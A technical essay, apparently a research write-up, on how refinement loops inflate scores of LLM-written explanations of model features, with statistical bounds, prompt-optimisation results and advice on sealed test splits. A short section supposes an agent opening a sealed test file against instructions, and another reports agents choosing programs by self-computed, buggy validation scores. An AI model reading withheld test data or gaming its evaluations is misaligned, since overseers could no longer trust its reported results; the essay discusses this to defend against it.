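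4. Multiply by √(m/N), because a smaller sample is noisier than the full table.

They applied this to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks on which 173 systems had scores. The top two were tied at 79.2%, and they estimated that selection had inflated the top score by 0.9 points. The simple formula would have given about 5 points if all 173 systems had been equally good with independent errors. The estimate was presumably lower because most systems were too far behind to win by luck and the leaders tended to solve the same tasks.

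With few test items, the normal approximation usually makes the estimate too high. Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, compared it with resampled results from language models and simpler classifiers. The largest errors came from classifiers that were all more than 95% accurate, since a score can't rise above 100%. For eight of these classifiers with eight test items each, the approximation predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

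They also prove that, whatever the shape of the distribution, the expected inflation is at most s(k − 1)/√k if no two candidates' errors are negatively correlated. For 40 candidates and s = 0.05, this limit is 0.31, almost three times the normal estimate for independent errors. The excess in their tests was far below the limit, so the normal estimate is the better guide to what usually happens.

All of these estimates assume that the candidates existed before anyone scored them, and a refinement loop violates that assumption. Resampling a finished table of scores accounts for luck in choosing among the explanations, but not for any luck that earlier feedback introduced into the explanations themselves. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by freezing a shortlist when the search ends and evaluating it on a separate pool of items.

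### How feedback can make the error larger

For k candidates fixed in advance, the expected maximum mₖ is at most √(2 ln k). Since s is proportional to 1/√n, the inflation scales roughly as √(log k / n). Squaring the number of candidates, from 40 to 1,600, multiplies this estimate by only √2.

If later candidates can combine information from earlier scores, the error can grow as √(k/n) instead. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrates this with an analyst who builds a model from useless predictors. The same argument applies to activations.

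Suppose an analyst has k clues, such as "mentions a kitchen" or "contains a semicolon", for predicting which of n passages activate a feature. The clues are unrelated to the feature, so in the long run each is right half the time, independently of the others. A correct prediction scores +1 and a wrong one −1, so each clue's true average is 0.

1. The analyst scores each clue on the n passages. By chance, its average will differ from 0, with a standard error of 1/√n.
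2. The analyst keeps the clues with positive averages and reverses the others, so that "contains a semicolon" might become "contains no semicolon". Every clue now has a positive average on these passages. A normal variable lies √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean on average, so the typical value is 0.8/√n.
3. The analyst adds the k clues together and divides by √k, which brings the standard deviation for a single passage back to about 1. On the same n passages, the combination has an average of k × (0.8/√n) / √k = 0.8√(k/n).
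4. On fresh passages, each clue still averages 0 whether or not the analyst reversed it, so the combination averages 0 too.

The combination does so well because the k clues' chance advantages all have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to k, while the noise on a single passage grows only as √k. The analyst needed only k + 1 scores, one for each clue and one for the combination, and used feedback once.

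To turn this into accuracy, let the clues vote on each passage and break ties at random. With 100 passages, the expected results are:

| Clues | Best single clue, same passages | Majority vote, same passages | Either one, fresh passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 60% | 50% |
| 40 | 61% | 69% | 50% |
| 400 | 65% | 95% | 50% |

Statisticians have known a version of this problem since 1983 as Freedman's paradox, in which a researcher picks the variables that look significant, fits a regression to them on the same data, and finds strong relationships where none exist.

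A refinement loop could do something similar by adding phrases one at a time and keeping those that raise the score. For example, the explanation "Oven temperatures in recipes, especially for sourdough, lasagne, glass dishes or fan ovens" might combine four lucky guesses. But a loop is unlikely to approach the worst case. The analyst's method needs many unrelated clues, a record of how each one did, and a way to weight them equally. A language model writing one sentence can include only a few clues, and the scorer may ignore some of them.

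### How much luck fits in a short explanation

Keeping an explanation short limits how far it can overfit, however the loop found it. The argument starts with one explanation written before anyone looked at the n test passages. If its score is the average of n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the score exceeds its true value by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²), by Hoeffding's inequality.

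Now give every possible explanation e a probability P(e), with all the probabilities adding up to no more than 1. Let δ be the total risk of error that is acceptable, say 5%, and allot each explanation the share δ · P(e). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives

gap ≤ √[(ln 1/P(e) + ln 1/δ) / 2n].

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds for every possible explanation at once. It therefore holds for whichever explanation the loop returns, even if the loop tried a million others and used every score it received.

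A language model can supply P, because it assigns a probability to any text. The term ln 1/P(e) then measures the explanation's length in a code that gives likely texts short descriptions, which is why results of this kind are called description-length bounds. Suppose an explanation has 30 tokens and costs 3 bits per token. That makes 90 bits, or 90 × ln 2 = 62.4 in natural-log units. With δ = 0.05, the second term is 3.0, and for n = 100 the gap is at most √(65.4/200) = 0.57. The table compares this with simpler cases at the same level of confidence:

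| Test passages | One explanation, fixed in advance | Best of 40, fixed in advance | Any 30-token explanation at 3 bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The guarantee is nearly useless for a typical loop. An explanation with 90% detection accuracy on 100 in-loop passages would be guaranteed a true accuracy of at least 33%, which is worse than guessing. Reducing the gap between measured and guaranteed accuracy to 0.05 would take about 13,000 passages, whereas a sealed test set needs about 600 for the same guarantee. Many features don't activate often enough to supply even 600 active passages.

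The bound is this weak on small sets because an explanation can be long enough to encode all the answers. Recording 50 yes-or-no answers takes 50 bits, so a 90-bit explanation could in principle record every answer in a set of 50 passages. A scorer could not decode such a message from ordinary English, but the bound still allows for this because it uses no information about how the scorer uses the explanation.

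The bound also requires that the test passages be independent of one another, that nobody has trained the scorer on them, and that P is fixed before anyone sees them. If the model that supplies P had the passages in its prompt, it would give a high probability to wording that fits their chance features, and the bound would no longer hold. The bound as stated does not cover simulation scores, because a correlation is not an average of separate values.

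*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) illustrates the last condition with an expert referee who fell asleep when the test set was created and has just woken up. The description length of a result is the number of bits this referee would need to reproduce it, since everything the referee already knew must be independent of the test set. ResNet-152, an image classifier, needed 426 bits when the referee was allowed to know an earlier model, AlexNet. Its error on 50,000 test images was 4.49%, and the bound put the true error at no more than 7.39%. Under the strictest count, the description grew to 1,032 bits and the bound to 9.49%. Although thousands of research teams had reused those images, what they had learned from them still fit into a fairly short description.

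Arora and Zhang count English as about 1 bit per character. At that rate, a 30-token explanation of 130 characters would take 130 bits instead of 90, and the limit for 1,000 passages would rise from 0.18 to 0.22.

### What happened when researchers applied such bounds to prompts

Nobody seems to have published bounds like these for explanations of neurons or features, but some exist for prompts, which are also short texts that people and programs revise to raise a score. In *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied prompts for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. They built each prompt one token at a time, always adding the token that most improved accuracy on the training images. They used a PAC-Bayes bound, which is more general because it also covers methods that choose a text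 at random. For a single chosen text, it is nearly the same as the formula above.

With plenty of data, the bound was close to the actual test error. On CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, the best prompts had a training error of 2.3% and a test error of 2.8%, and the bound was 6.3%. With only 20 training images per class, training error was 2.0%, test error was 13.8% and the bound was 63%. The bound greatly overstated the overfitting in the second case, but test error was still almost 12 points higher than training error.

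Akinwande and colleagues also replaced some of the training labels with random ones. The prompts could not memorise random labels as a large neural network can, and their training accuracy fell as the share of random labels rose. This supports the idea that a short text can fit few chance patterns in the data, at least when there are far more examples than the text could record. The gap between training and test accuracy also grew with prompt length.

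In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) searched for a prompt to detect hate speech using 150 to 300 examples, which is closer to the size of the sets in a refinement loop. One search minimised the bound and produced "Is this hate speech?", which had a test error of 11.2% and a bound of 46.8%. Another search selected for accuracy alone and produced a 30-word prompt listing several grounds for prejudice. Its training error was lower, at 8.7% compared with 13.1%, but its test error was higher, at 14.1%. Its bound was over 100%, which guarantees nothing. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

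Their figures give a rough check on the assumption of 3 bits per token. The 30-word prompt took 83.3 natural-log units, or 120 bits, to encode, which is 3.2 bits per token if each word and punctuation mark is one token. "Is this hate speech?" took 25 bits, or about 5 per token, so very short texts may need more than 3 bits per token. The number of bits also depends on the context given to the model supplying P. A handwritten prompt took 39.6 natural-log units with no context and 26.9 after a sentence introducing the task. A fixed introduction such as "This phrase describes what a feature responds to" could similarly tighten the bound for explanations, as long as its author hadn't seen the test passages.

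A better proof cannot remove the dependence on length altogether, because prompts whose length grows in proportion to the data set can fit it without generalising. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows this, and also shows that performance carries over to new data when the data set is much larger than the prompt is long.

### Which loops are most at risk

The formula for detection shows how much each choice in a loop's design matters. Starting from 40 candidates tested on the same 50 passages, with q = 0.1, the estimated inflation changes as follows:

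| Design | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.068 |
| 200 passages instead of 50 | 0.034 |
| 5 candidates instead of 40 | 0.037 |
| 200 candidates instead of 40 | 0.087 |
| More varied candidates (q = 0.2) | 0.097 |
| A separate set of 50 passages for each candidate, all 80% accurate | 0.122 |

Small test sets are the most serious risk, and adding passages is the simplest remedy. Reducing the number of candidates also lowers the inflation, but it may sacrifice real improvements, since a loop with five attempts has fewer chances of finding a good explanation. More varied candidates increase the inflation, but the variety is useful because it gives the loop more to choose from.

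The last row resembles InterpAgent, which apparently built new prompts for each candidate. Testing candidates on separate passages makes their errors independent, which inflates the winner's score more, and splitting a fixed number of passages among them inflates it further. Viakhirev and colleagues tested eight versions of a language-model setup using 64 questions. The winner's score exceeded the best version's true accuracy by an average of 3.1 points when all eight versions answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight.

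The table leaves out the effect of feedback, which depends on how much information the explainer receives. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) applies the description-length argument to the feedback instead of the final text. If all the feedback a loop receives from the test passages fits into b bits, the loop can end with at most 2ᵇ explanations once any random choices that don't depend on the data are fixed, so b · ln 2 can replace the term ln 1/P(e).

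If a loop runs five rounds of eight candidates, tells the explainer only which candidate won each round, and keeps the last winner as the final explanation, the explainer receives 3 bits per round, or 15 bits in total. With 1,000 passages, the gap is then at most 0.08 instead of 0.18. If the explainer instead receives all 40 exact scores, at about 10 bits each, the total is 400 bits, which is more than the explanation itself could hold. Showing the explainer the passages it got wrong reveals even more. However, withholding the scores and mistakes would probably make revisions less useful.

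Long explanations that list particular tokens or topics combine several of these risks. Each item can match one or two test passages, the loop can add items one by one as scores come in, and a scorer can apply them almost mechanically. A short explanation such as "oven temperatures in recipes" is much harder to fit to individual passages in this way. A strict word limit therefore lowers the risk, but it will worsen the explanation of a feature that does respond to an arbitrary list of words.

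## Comparing the estimate with overfitting measured in similar searches

For a loop that scores 40 candidates on 50 passages, selection inflates the score by roughly 4 to 10 points out of 100 by the formula, and feedback may add more. Researchers could check this by rescoring refined explanations on activations the loop never used and measuring how far the scores fall. The papers on *NeuronScope*, SAGE, InterpAgent and LINE don't make that comparison. Han and colleagues come closest with SAGE's separate final test, but their loop never computes the same score, so the drop can't be measured.

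The 1,550 "held-out" features in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) are features that the researchers kept out of the explainer's training. They test whether the explainer can handle new features, but they don't test whether a refined explanation keeps its score on new text, so the term can be misleading here.

For now, most of the evidence has to come from other searches with the same structure, in which a program proposes candidates, the candidate with the best score on limited data is chosen, and someone reports that score.

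### Prompt optimisation

The most similar search is automatic prompt optimisation, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions for another. An explanation is in effect a prompt, since the scorer uses it to answer a set of questions about passages.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) introduced OPRO, an early method whose prompts were often 5% to 20% more accurate on the training examples than on the test examples. The paper argues that this does little harm if all prompts overfit by a similar amount, because the prompt with the highest training accuracy is then still the best one. Accuracy on a separate validation set did rise and fall with training accuracy. The argument is reasonable for choosing between explanations, but it doesn't help estimate how accurate the chosen explanation is. *Learning from Contrastive Prompts* (2024) found less overfitting with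 a different method, whose training accuracy was similar to or lower than its validation accuracy.

Mitra and Mahmud (2026) give more detailed figures in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models over at most three rounds. GPT-5 learned mainly from one set of examples, while the researchers scored the prompts on a validation set of 14 to 32 examples and held out a test set. In the 17 runs that returned a rewritten prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about a third of the gain did not carry over to new examples. But this 2.7-point gap could be due to chance, since its standard error, estimated from the variation between runs, is about 2.0.

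The runs used two different rules for choosing the final prompt, which offers a rough way to look for the effect of selection. Sorting the individual results by rule gives these averages, in percentage points:

| Final prompt | Runs | Gain on validation | Gain on test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the last round, whatever its score | 8 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Highest validation score | 9 | 8.0 | 6.7 |

The second row has a smaller gap than the first, about 1 point compared with 4. We would expect it to have the larger gap if picking the highest score were the main cause. However, the rows cover different tasks and models, and the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance.

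The formula predicts inflation of about 4 points for the second row. On the tasks with round-by-round results, about 13% of validation answers changed between right and wrong from one rewritten prompt to the next. At that rate, the score of the best of three prompts on 25 examples would be inflated by 0.85 × √(0.13/50) = 0.043. The measured gap of 1 point has a standard error of more than 3 points, so it is compatible with both the prediction and no inflation. Measuring an effect of this size would take many more runs or much larger test sets.

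Mitra and Mahmud also ran the optimiser ten more times on one task, deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. In five of the runs, GPT-5 could see which validation answers its last rewrite had changed. The prompts from these runs gained an average of 4.8 points on validation and lost 5.3 on test. In the other five runs, GPT-5 didn't see the validation answers, and the prompts gained an average of 2.4 points on validation and lost 5.7 on test. All ten runs started from the same first rewrite and used the same 25 validation and 49 test examples, so an unlucky split could explain much of the gap between validation and test. Seeing the validation answers widened that gap by only two points, which is within the variation between runs.

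Seeing all the mistakes can raise the score far more than choosing between prompts does. In a separate trial on the same task, two rounds of rewriting raised the number of correct test answers from 44 to 47 out of 64 when GPT-5 couldn't see the test examples, and to 61 when it received them as feedback. The difference between the two results is 14 answers, or 22 percentage points, whereas picking the better of two prompts on 64 examples would typically add only 2 or 3 points. This was a single trial, but the difference is too large to put down to luck.

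A refinement loop does much the same thing when it shows the explainer the passages it got wrong and then scores the revised explanation on the same passages. The effect should be smaller, because an explanation can hold fewer answers. Some of the prompts in Mitra and Mahmud's main runs were over a thousand words long, while a typical explanation is a sentence or two.

Results for GEPA, a widely used optimiser, suggest that the amount of data matters a lot. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) used one set of examples for the optimiser to learn from and another to select the winning prompt. With GPT-4.1 Mini, average test accuracy over six tasks rose from 53.0% to 65.2%, and they report a smaller gap between validation and test than with earlier methods. But with a smaller model, one variant of GEPA lowered test accuracy on an instruction-following task from 36.9% to 28.2%. The original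 prompt was among the candidates, so the winner must have scored at least as well as the original on validation.

In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% with only 30 training examples, down from 62.4% for the starting prompt. *MAGE* attributes the drop to overfitting, which is plausible, but a drop this large could also have a simpler cause, such as a prompt that disrupts the expected answer format.

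In *BayesPO* (2026), the optimiser more than halved its own measure of error on six examples of a task called Membership, but test accuracy fell from 81% to 49%. The cause was visible in the new prompt, which contained an overly specific rule about length that probably fit the six examples and little else. The same method, also using six examples, raised accuracy from 10% to 63% on another task, and the in-loop score improved in both cases.

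Small sets can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development examples right, but their accuracy differed by 8.3 percentage points on 120 new ones. Many features have no more than a few dozen scoring passages, so a loop may often be choosing between explanations when their scores don't show which is better.

### Research agents that choose by validation score

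AI research agents carry out a similar search, but they revise programs instead of sentences. Researchers often test them on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model. An agent writes a program, computes a validation score, revises the program, and submits the version with the highest score. A separate test set then determines whether the submission would have won a medal.

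*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) plots the medal rate of an agent called AIDE over a 24-hour run. The rate kept rising when calculated from validation scores, but levelled off and then fell slightly when calculated from test scores. In longer runs, one of the paper's own agents improved for about 50 hours and then got worse.

They also chose each final program by its test score instead of its validation score, without changing the search. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. The increase is better understood as an upper limit on what choosing by validation score loses compared with a perfect choice among the same programs, because picking the highest test score also favors programs that were lucky on the test set.

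Toledo and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting, but *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how programs were scored. In earlier systems, agents set up their own validation tests and reported their own scores, so a program could get the best score because of an easy data split or a bug in the scoring code. When the AIRA2 system worked this way, it beat an average of 56.8% of human competitors after 24 hours and 56.3% after 72. When the researchers instead gave every program the same hidden validation examples and computed the scores themselves, the averages rose to 71.8% and 76.0%.

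AIRA2 normally uses one hidden set to guide the search and another to choose the final program. Using the first set for both made little difference, and test performance kept improving. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline, not memorisation of the validation data. The chosen program still scored about 4 percentile points below the one with the best test score.

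This is good evidence that a long search doesn't have to overfit badly. But selecting a program because it got a lucky split is also selection inflation, so the earlier agents were overfitting in the sense that matters for a reported score. The hidden evaluation also changed several things at once, including who computed the scores, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from using the same examples for every program.

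*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need for Autonomous ML Engineering?* (2026) also suggests that different splits are part of the problem. When independent attempts each create their own validation split, their scores aren't directly comparable, so choosing the highest one works less well. InterpAgent apparently has the same weakness.

Overfitting may not require many candidates. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, agents that run one experiment at a time can test only about 1 to 20 programs a day on the heaviest tasks, though they can test more on lighter ones. A refinement loop can easily test 40 explanations of one feature. But even a tenth of a competition's training data usually contains far more than 50 examples, so each program's score is more precise than a typical explanation's.

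### Publishing the best of many private variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how selection can raise scores even without feedback. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having people vote between pairs of answers. Some companies could test several variants of a model privately and publish only the one with the highest score. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the expected best score by about 50 points.

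If the scores are normally distributed, that implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants. Readers of the leaderboard couldn't tell how much of such a gain was luck, because they saw one score and didn't know how many others the company had discarded. The same problem arises when a paper reports a refined explanation's score without the number of candidates tried.

### Why ImageNet and Kaggle held up better

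Reusing a test set doesn't always do much harm. Researchers had compared image classifiers on the same public test sets for years, and many expected the published accuracies to be badly inflated. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) tested this by collecting new images, following the original process as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 4% to 10% for a broad range of models, but newer models with higher original accuracy tended to lose less.

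*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) extended the study to ImageNet, a larger collection. Accuracy fell there too, but the models ranked in almost the same order. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old images came with a gain of more than one point on the new ones, whereas the gain should have been less than one point if much of the progress had come from overfitting. The paper concludes that the new images were probably slightly harder, which would make the drop a case of sampling mismatch.

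Every Kaggle competition tests the effect of reusing test data. Contestants can see their scores on a public part of the test set throughout, but a private part decides the final ranking. In a 2019 meta-analysis of more than a hundred competitions, Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and private rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also observes that public and private scores generally move together, though both can vary considerably.

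These results don't contradict the formula. Suppose 10,000 classifiers, all 80% accurate and with independent errors, were tested on 50,000 ImageNet images. The best score would be only about 0.7 points too high, which is hard to notice next to the drop caused by harder images. With 40 equally accurate explanations and 50 passages, the same calculation gives 12 points. The most important difference between the two cases is the size of the test set, and refinement loops overfit much more because theirs is so small.

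Similarity between candidates also reduces overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that different image classifiers tend to give the same answers, which lets researchers reuse a test set more often before they overfit to it. Similarity between paraphrased explanations probably has the same effect, which is why the estimate for a loop is 4 to 10 points rather than 12.

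A third protection is that most people don't deliberately exploit noise in a test set. Lubos Motl's team was an exception in a 2014 Kaggle competition on detecting the Higgs boson, which had almost 2,000 participants. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. It finished first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the private one. Its public results had a sharp peak that didn't appear in its private results at the same settings.

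*The Ladder* (2015) explains that Kaggle makes this kind of search harder by limiting how often contestants can submit and, to some extent, how precisely they see their scores. A refinement loop usually has no such limits. An explainer that sees every earlier score, as in *NeuronScope*, is closer to Motl's team than to an ordinary researcher. Having a language model write short explanations is a much less efficient way to search than adjusting numerical parameters, but it uses the score to guide the search just as deliberately.

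Prompt optimisation is therefore a better guide to overfitting in refinement loops than ImageNet or most of Kaggle. For a loop with about 50 passages per unit and dozens of candidates, inflation of several points is a sensible default. The inflation could be larger if the explainer sees its mistakes and can write long explanations. With thousands of passages per unit, it would probably be too small to matter.

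### Measuring the gap round by round

A fairly simple experiment could replace this assumption with a measurement. Researchers would take perhaps 200 features, collect 100 passages for each, and randomly assign half of each feature's passages to the loop and half to a sealed test set. The loop would save its first explanation and the one it ranked highest after each round. Once every loop had finished, the researchers would score the saved explanations on the sealed passages, then plot the average scores on the loop's passages and the sealed passages by round.

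The formula predicts what the plot would look like if refinement achieved nothing. Suppose that each round adds eight candidates, all explanations are 80% accurate, and any two differ in correctness on a tenth of the passages:

| | First explanation | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New candidates so far | 0 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| In-loop score | 80.0% | 84.5% | 85.6% | 86.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
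| Sealed score | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

The in-loop score levels off much as the scores in *NeuronScope* did, so we can distinguish real progress from luck only by using the sealed score. If the sealed score rose too, the loop would be improving its explanations, and the gap between the two scores would be the amount of inflation. If the sealed score fell while the in-loop score kept rising, as happened with AIDE's medals, the later rounds would be making the explanations worse.

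A gap between scores on two sets isn't always due to overfitting, because one set may be harder. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of engineering tasks, therefore compares an agent's gap with the gap of a fixed reference design on the same data. In a task about multistorey concrete buildings, the agents' gap was 0.107 larger than the reference's on the benchmark's reward scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.019 to 0.187. About half of this excess was related to building size, which counted for more in the hidden set. In a refinement loop, the first explanation can serve as the reference. The explainer wrote it before the loop scored anything, so its two scores should be about equal on average, and researchers can subtract any difference from the later gaps.

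The control suggested for InterpAgent would help here too. If the explainer wrote 40 explanations without feedback, the gap for the best of them would show the effect of selection alone. A larger gap in the refinement loop would suggest that feedback caused the difference, though the researchers should check that the loop's candidates weren't just more varied.

A team that already runs such a loop could do the experiment with little extra work. Scoring six saved explanations on 50 sealed passages takes about 15% as many judgements as scoring 41 explanations inside the loop. The gap would be uncertain by about 8 points for a single feature, but by only about 0.6 points when averaged over 200 features.

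Rarely active features, which are most at risk of overfitting, don't have enough passages for this. Researchers could imitate them by giving the loop only 12, then 50, then 200 passages from common features. If the formula is right, the inflation should roughly halve at each step.

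## Splitting activation data for an independent final score

The round-by-round experiment needs passages that the loop never touches, and so does any final score that hopes to be free of selection inflation. The usual design divides each unit's passages into three sets. For a feature with 200 active passages, the division might look like this:

| Set | Purpose | What the explainer gets from it | Active passages |
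|---|---|---|---|
| Writing set | Examples for the first explanation | Texts and activations | 40 |
| In-loop set | Scoring, revising, selecting, stopping | Scores and mistakes | 60 |
| Sealed test set | One final score | Nothing | 100 |

The second and third sets also need inactive passages, which are much easier to find than active ones. Keeping the first two sets separate helps the loop work well, because an explanation that merely listed the contents of the writing set would score highly on that set. The two sets become less separate as the explainer sees its mistakes on the second, but the final score doesn't depend on their separation.

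Before opening the sealed set, the team has to freeze everything it could change in response to the result: the explanation of each unit, the list of units to report (including those that went badly), the scorer and its prompt, and the method for computing the score. If someone adjusts the scorer's prompt after seeing a disappointing result, the sealed set becomes an in-loop set, and another independent score would require new passages.

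### Keeping an agent away from the test set

An agent that can run its own code might open the test file while looking for more examples, even if its instructions say not to, whereas a fixed script reads only the files named in its code. The two agents in Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system share a Python environment with persistent memory, so a later step can access whatever an earlier step loaded. *Agentic-imodels* (2026), which has agents develop interpretability tools and judges them on held-out tests, suggests making both the tests and the loop more robust to increasingly sophisticated agents.

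The sealed passages should be stored where the agent's account can't read them. A separate program can score the final explanations and write the results somewhere the agent can't access either. If the agent can run the model, it could recompute the recorded activations from the text even if they are hidden from it, so the documents must also be kept out of any corpus or search tool it uses.

An interpreter with narrower access is easier to keep away from sealed documents. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) requests experiments, and an outside program runs them. Such a program could reject and log any request that involves sealed documents.

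### Splitting by document and corpus

Each document should go entirely into one set, because assigning tokens or short passages at random can put related text in both the explainer's data and the test. For example, a recipe page may say "Bake at 180 degrees" in its summary and again in step four, and the explainer may receive one copy while the test uses the other. Even without repetition, passages from one page share a topic, an author and a format. Paulo and colleagues recorded activations in stretches of 256 tokens and used passages of 32 tokens, so a single stretch could supply eight related passages.

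Splitting by document still leaves near-duplicates in different splits, since the same recipe may appear on thirty websites under different introductions. Grouping documents that share long runs of words and assigning each group to one split prevents this. The grouping matters most for features that respond to licences, cookie notices and other copied text.

A bias can also run through the whole corpus. If every recipe comes from British websites, an explanation that wrongly limits the feature to Celsius will pass a test on new pages from the same sites. How often a feature activates also depends on the corpus. Paulo and colleagues found that about 30% of features in the large SAE activated no more than 200 times in the main sample, but the share fell to 15% on the Pile, a collection closer to the model's training data.

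van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, explained and scored the same features on four corpora. Even between the Pile and C4, which both consist of general web text, the ten features with the highest simulation scores overlapped no more than two random lists would.

A sealed test set from the corpus used for refinement shows how much selection inflated the explanation's score, and a second sealed test set from another corpus shows how well the explanation holds on other text. The team should report the two scores separately. If only the second is low, the explanation may describe a quirk of the first corpus, or the feature may behave differently in other text.

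### The overlap in Delphi

A coding error can show the explainer test examples even when the plan keeps them separate. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (October 2026) reported that the Delphi library had shown the explainer 10 of the 50 test examples for every feature examined. Programs make random choices using a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. Delphi reset the generator to the same seed for the explainer's examples and the test examples, so some of the choices coincided. Chen noticed this while replicating the library's sampling code for a study of other flaws.

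Chen doesn't estimate how much the overlap raises scores, but its effect on a single explanation is easy to bound. If an explanation correctly classifies all ten examples the explainer read and 80% of the 40 it didn't, it would score 42 out of 50, or 84%, which is four points higher than its score on unseen examples alone.

A program should shuffle the documents once, cut the list into three parts, and stop with an error if any document appears in two of them. Drawing the sets separately with different seeds wouldn't reliably prevent overlap. If it draws 40 of a feature's 200 active passages for the explainer and independently draws 50 for the test, the two draws will share 40 × 50 / 200 = 10 passages on average.

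That last check is worth running on any pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues describe their scoring sequences as held out. But they describe both the explainer's examples and the active examples for detection as the ten sequences with the highest activations, so the two sets may be identical.

### Choosing and weighting the passages

A clean split doesn't settle which passages belong in the test. Take the explanation "oven temperatures in recipes" and a sealed set with 50 passages of each of four types. The numbers here are invented:

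| Type of passage | Share of ordinary text | Scorer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly active | 0.01% | 96% |
| Weakly active | 0.09% | 64% |
| Inactive but closely similar, such as recipes with other numbers | 0.5% | 80% |
| Inactive and random | 99.4% | 100% |

Different claims require different weights:

| Claim | Weighting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation separates the passages in this test | All four types equally | 85% |
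| It covers the text that activates the feature | Active types by their share of text | 67% |
| The feature is active where the explanation says it is | "Yes" answers by their share of text | 40% |
| The scorer is right about ordinary text | All four types by their share of text | 99.87% |

The 40% is calculated for a hypothetical set of 100,000 ordinary passages. The scorer would answer yes to about 67 of the 100 active ones and to 100 of the 500 similar ones, so only about 67 of its 167 yes answers would be correct. The high figure in the last row means almost nothing, because a scorer that always answered no would get 99.90%.

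The 40% could also be far too high. If the scorer wrongly answered yes to 1% of random passages, the true figure would be about 6%, but a sample of 50 random passages would contain no such mistake 60% of the time. Adding several hundred random inactive passages would help check for this and takes little compute. The problem is worse for rarer features, and Paulo and colleagues say an SAE feature activates in less than 0.01% of contexts.

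For most explanations, readers care about the second and third claims. A team can report both from one test if it records results separately for each type of passage. If it adds more active passages, they should be weakly active ones, which account for most of the weight and most of the uncertainty in the 67%. Like the other test passages, the similar passages must be new to the refinement loop. The way a pipeline cuts and marks passages can also reveal the answers, and changing the weights won't correct that.

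### How many passages a test needs

For a detection accuracy near 80%, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives these standard errors. The last column gives the standard error of the difference in accuracy between two explanations tested on the same passages, assuming that one is right and the other wrong on a tenth of them.

| Sealed passages | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval | Standard error of a difference |
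|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 69% to 91% | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 72% to 88% | 0.032 |
| 300 | 0.023 | 75% to 85% | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 78% to 82% | 0.010 |

A test on 50 passages is enough to identify a bad explanation but too small to confirm a modest improvement. A team would need about 300 passages to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of five points. Testing the first and final explanations on the same passages makes a gain easier to detect, because passages that are equally easy or hard for both don't affect the difference between their scores.

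These figures assume independent passages. Suppose 100 passages come from 20 documents, five from each, and results within a document have a correlation of 0.5. The effective sample size is then about 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 33, and the standard error rises from 0.040 to 0.069.

With very few passages, even choosing between two explanations is unreliable. Chen scored the published explanations of 49 features, most of which had two explanations each. The scoring used ten passages of natural text per feature and the 25 shorter passages that Neuronpedia stores for each feature. When Chen split each set in half, different explanations scored best in the two halves for 25% to 31% of features. Random choices would have differed about half the time.

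Averaging scores over many units makes claims about a method much more precise. Suppose a team tests 200 units on 50 passages each, and the units' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15. The standard error of the average accuracy is then about 0.011. Spreading the same 10,000 passages over 500 units, with 20 each, reduces it to 0.008, but raises the standard error of each unit's own score from 0.057 to about 0.09. Testing many units is therefore better for showing that refinement works, but relying on a single explanation requires many passages for that unit.

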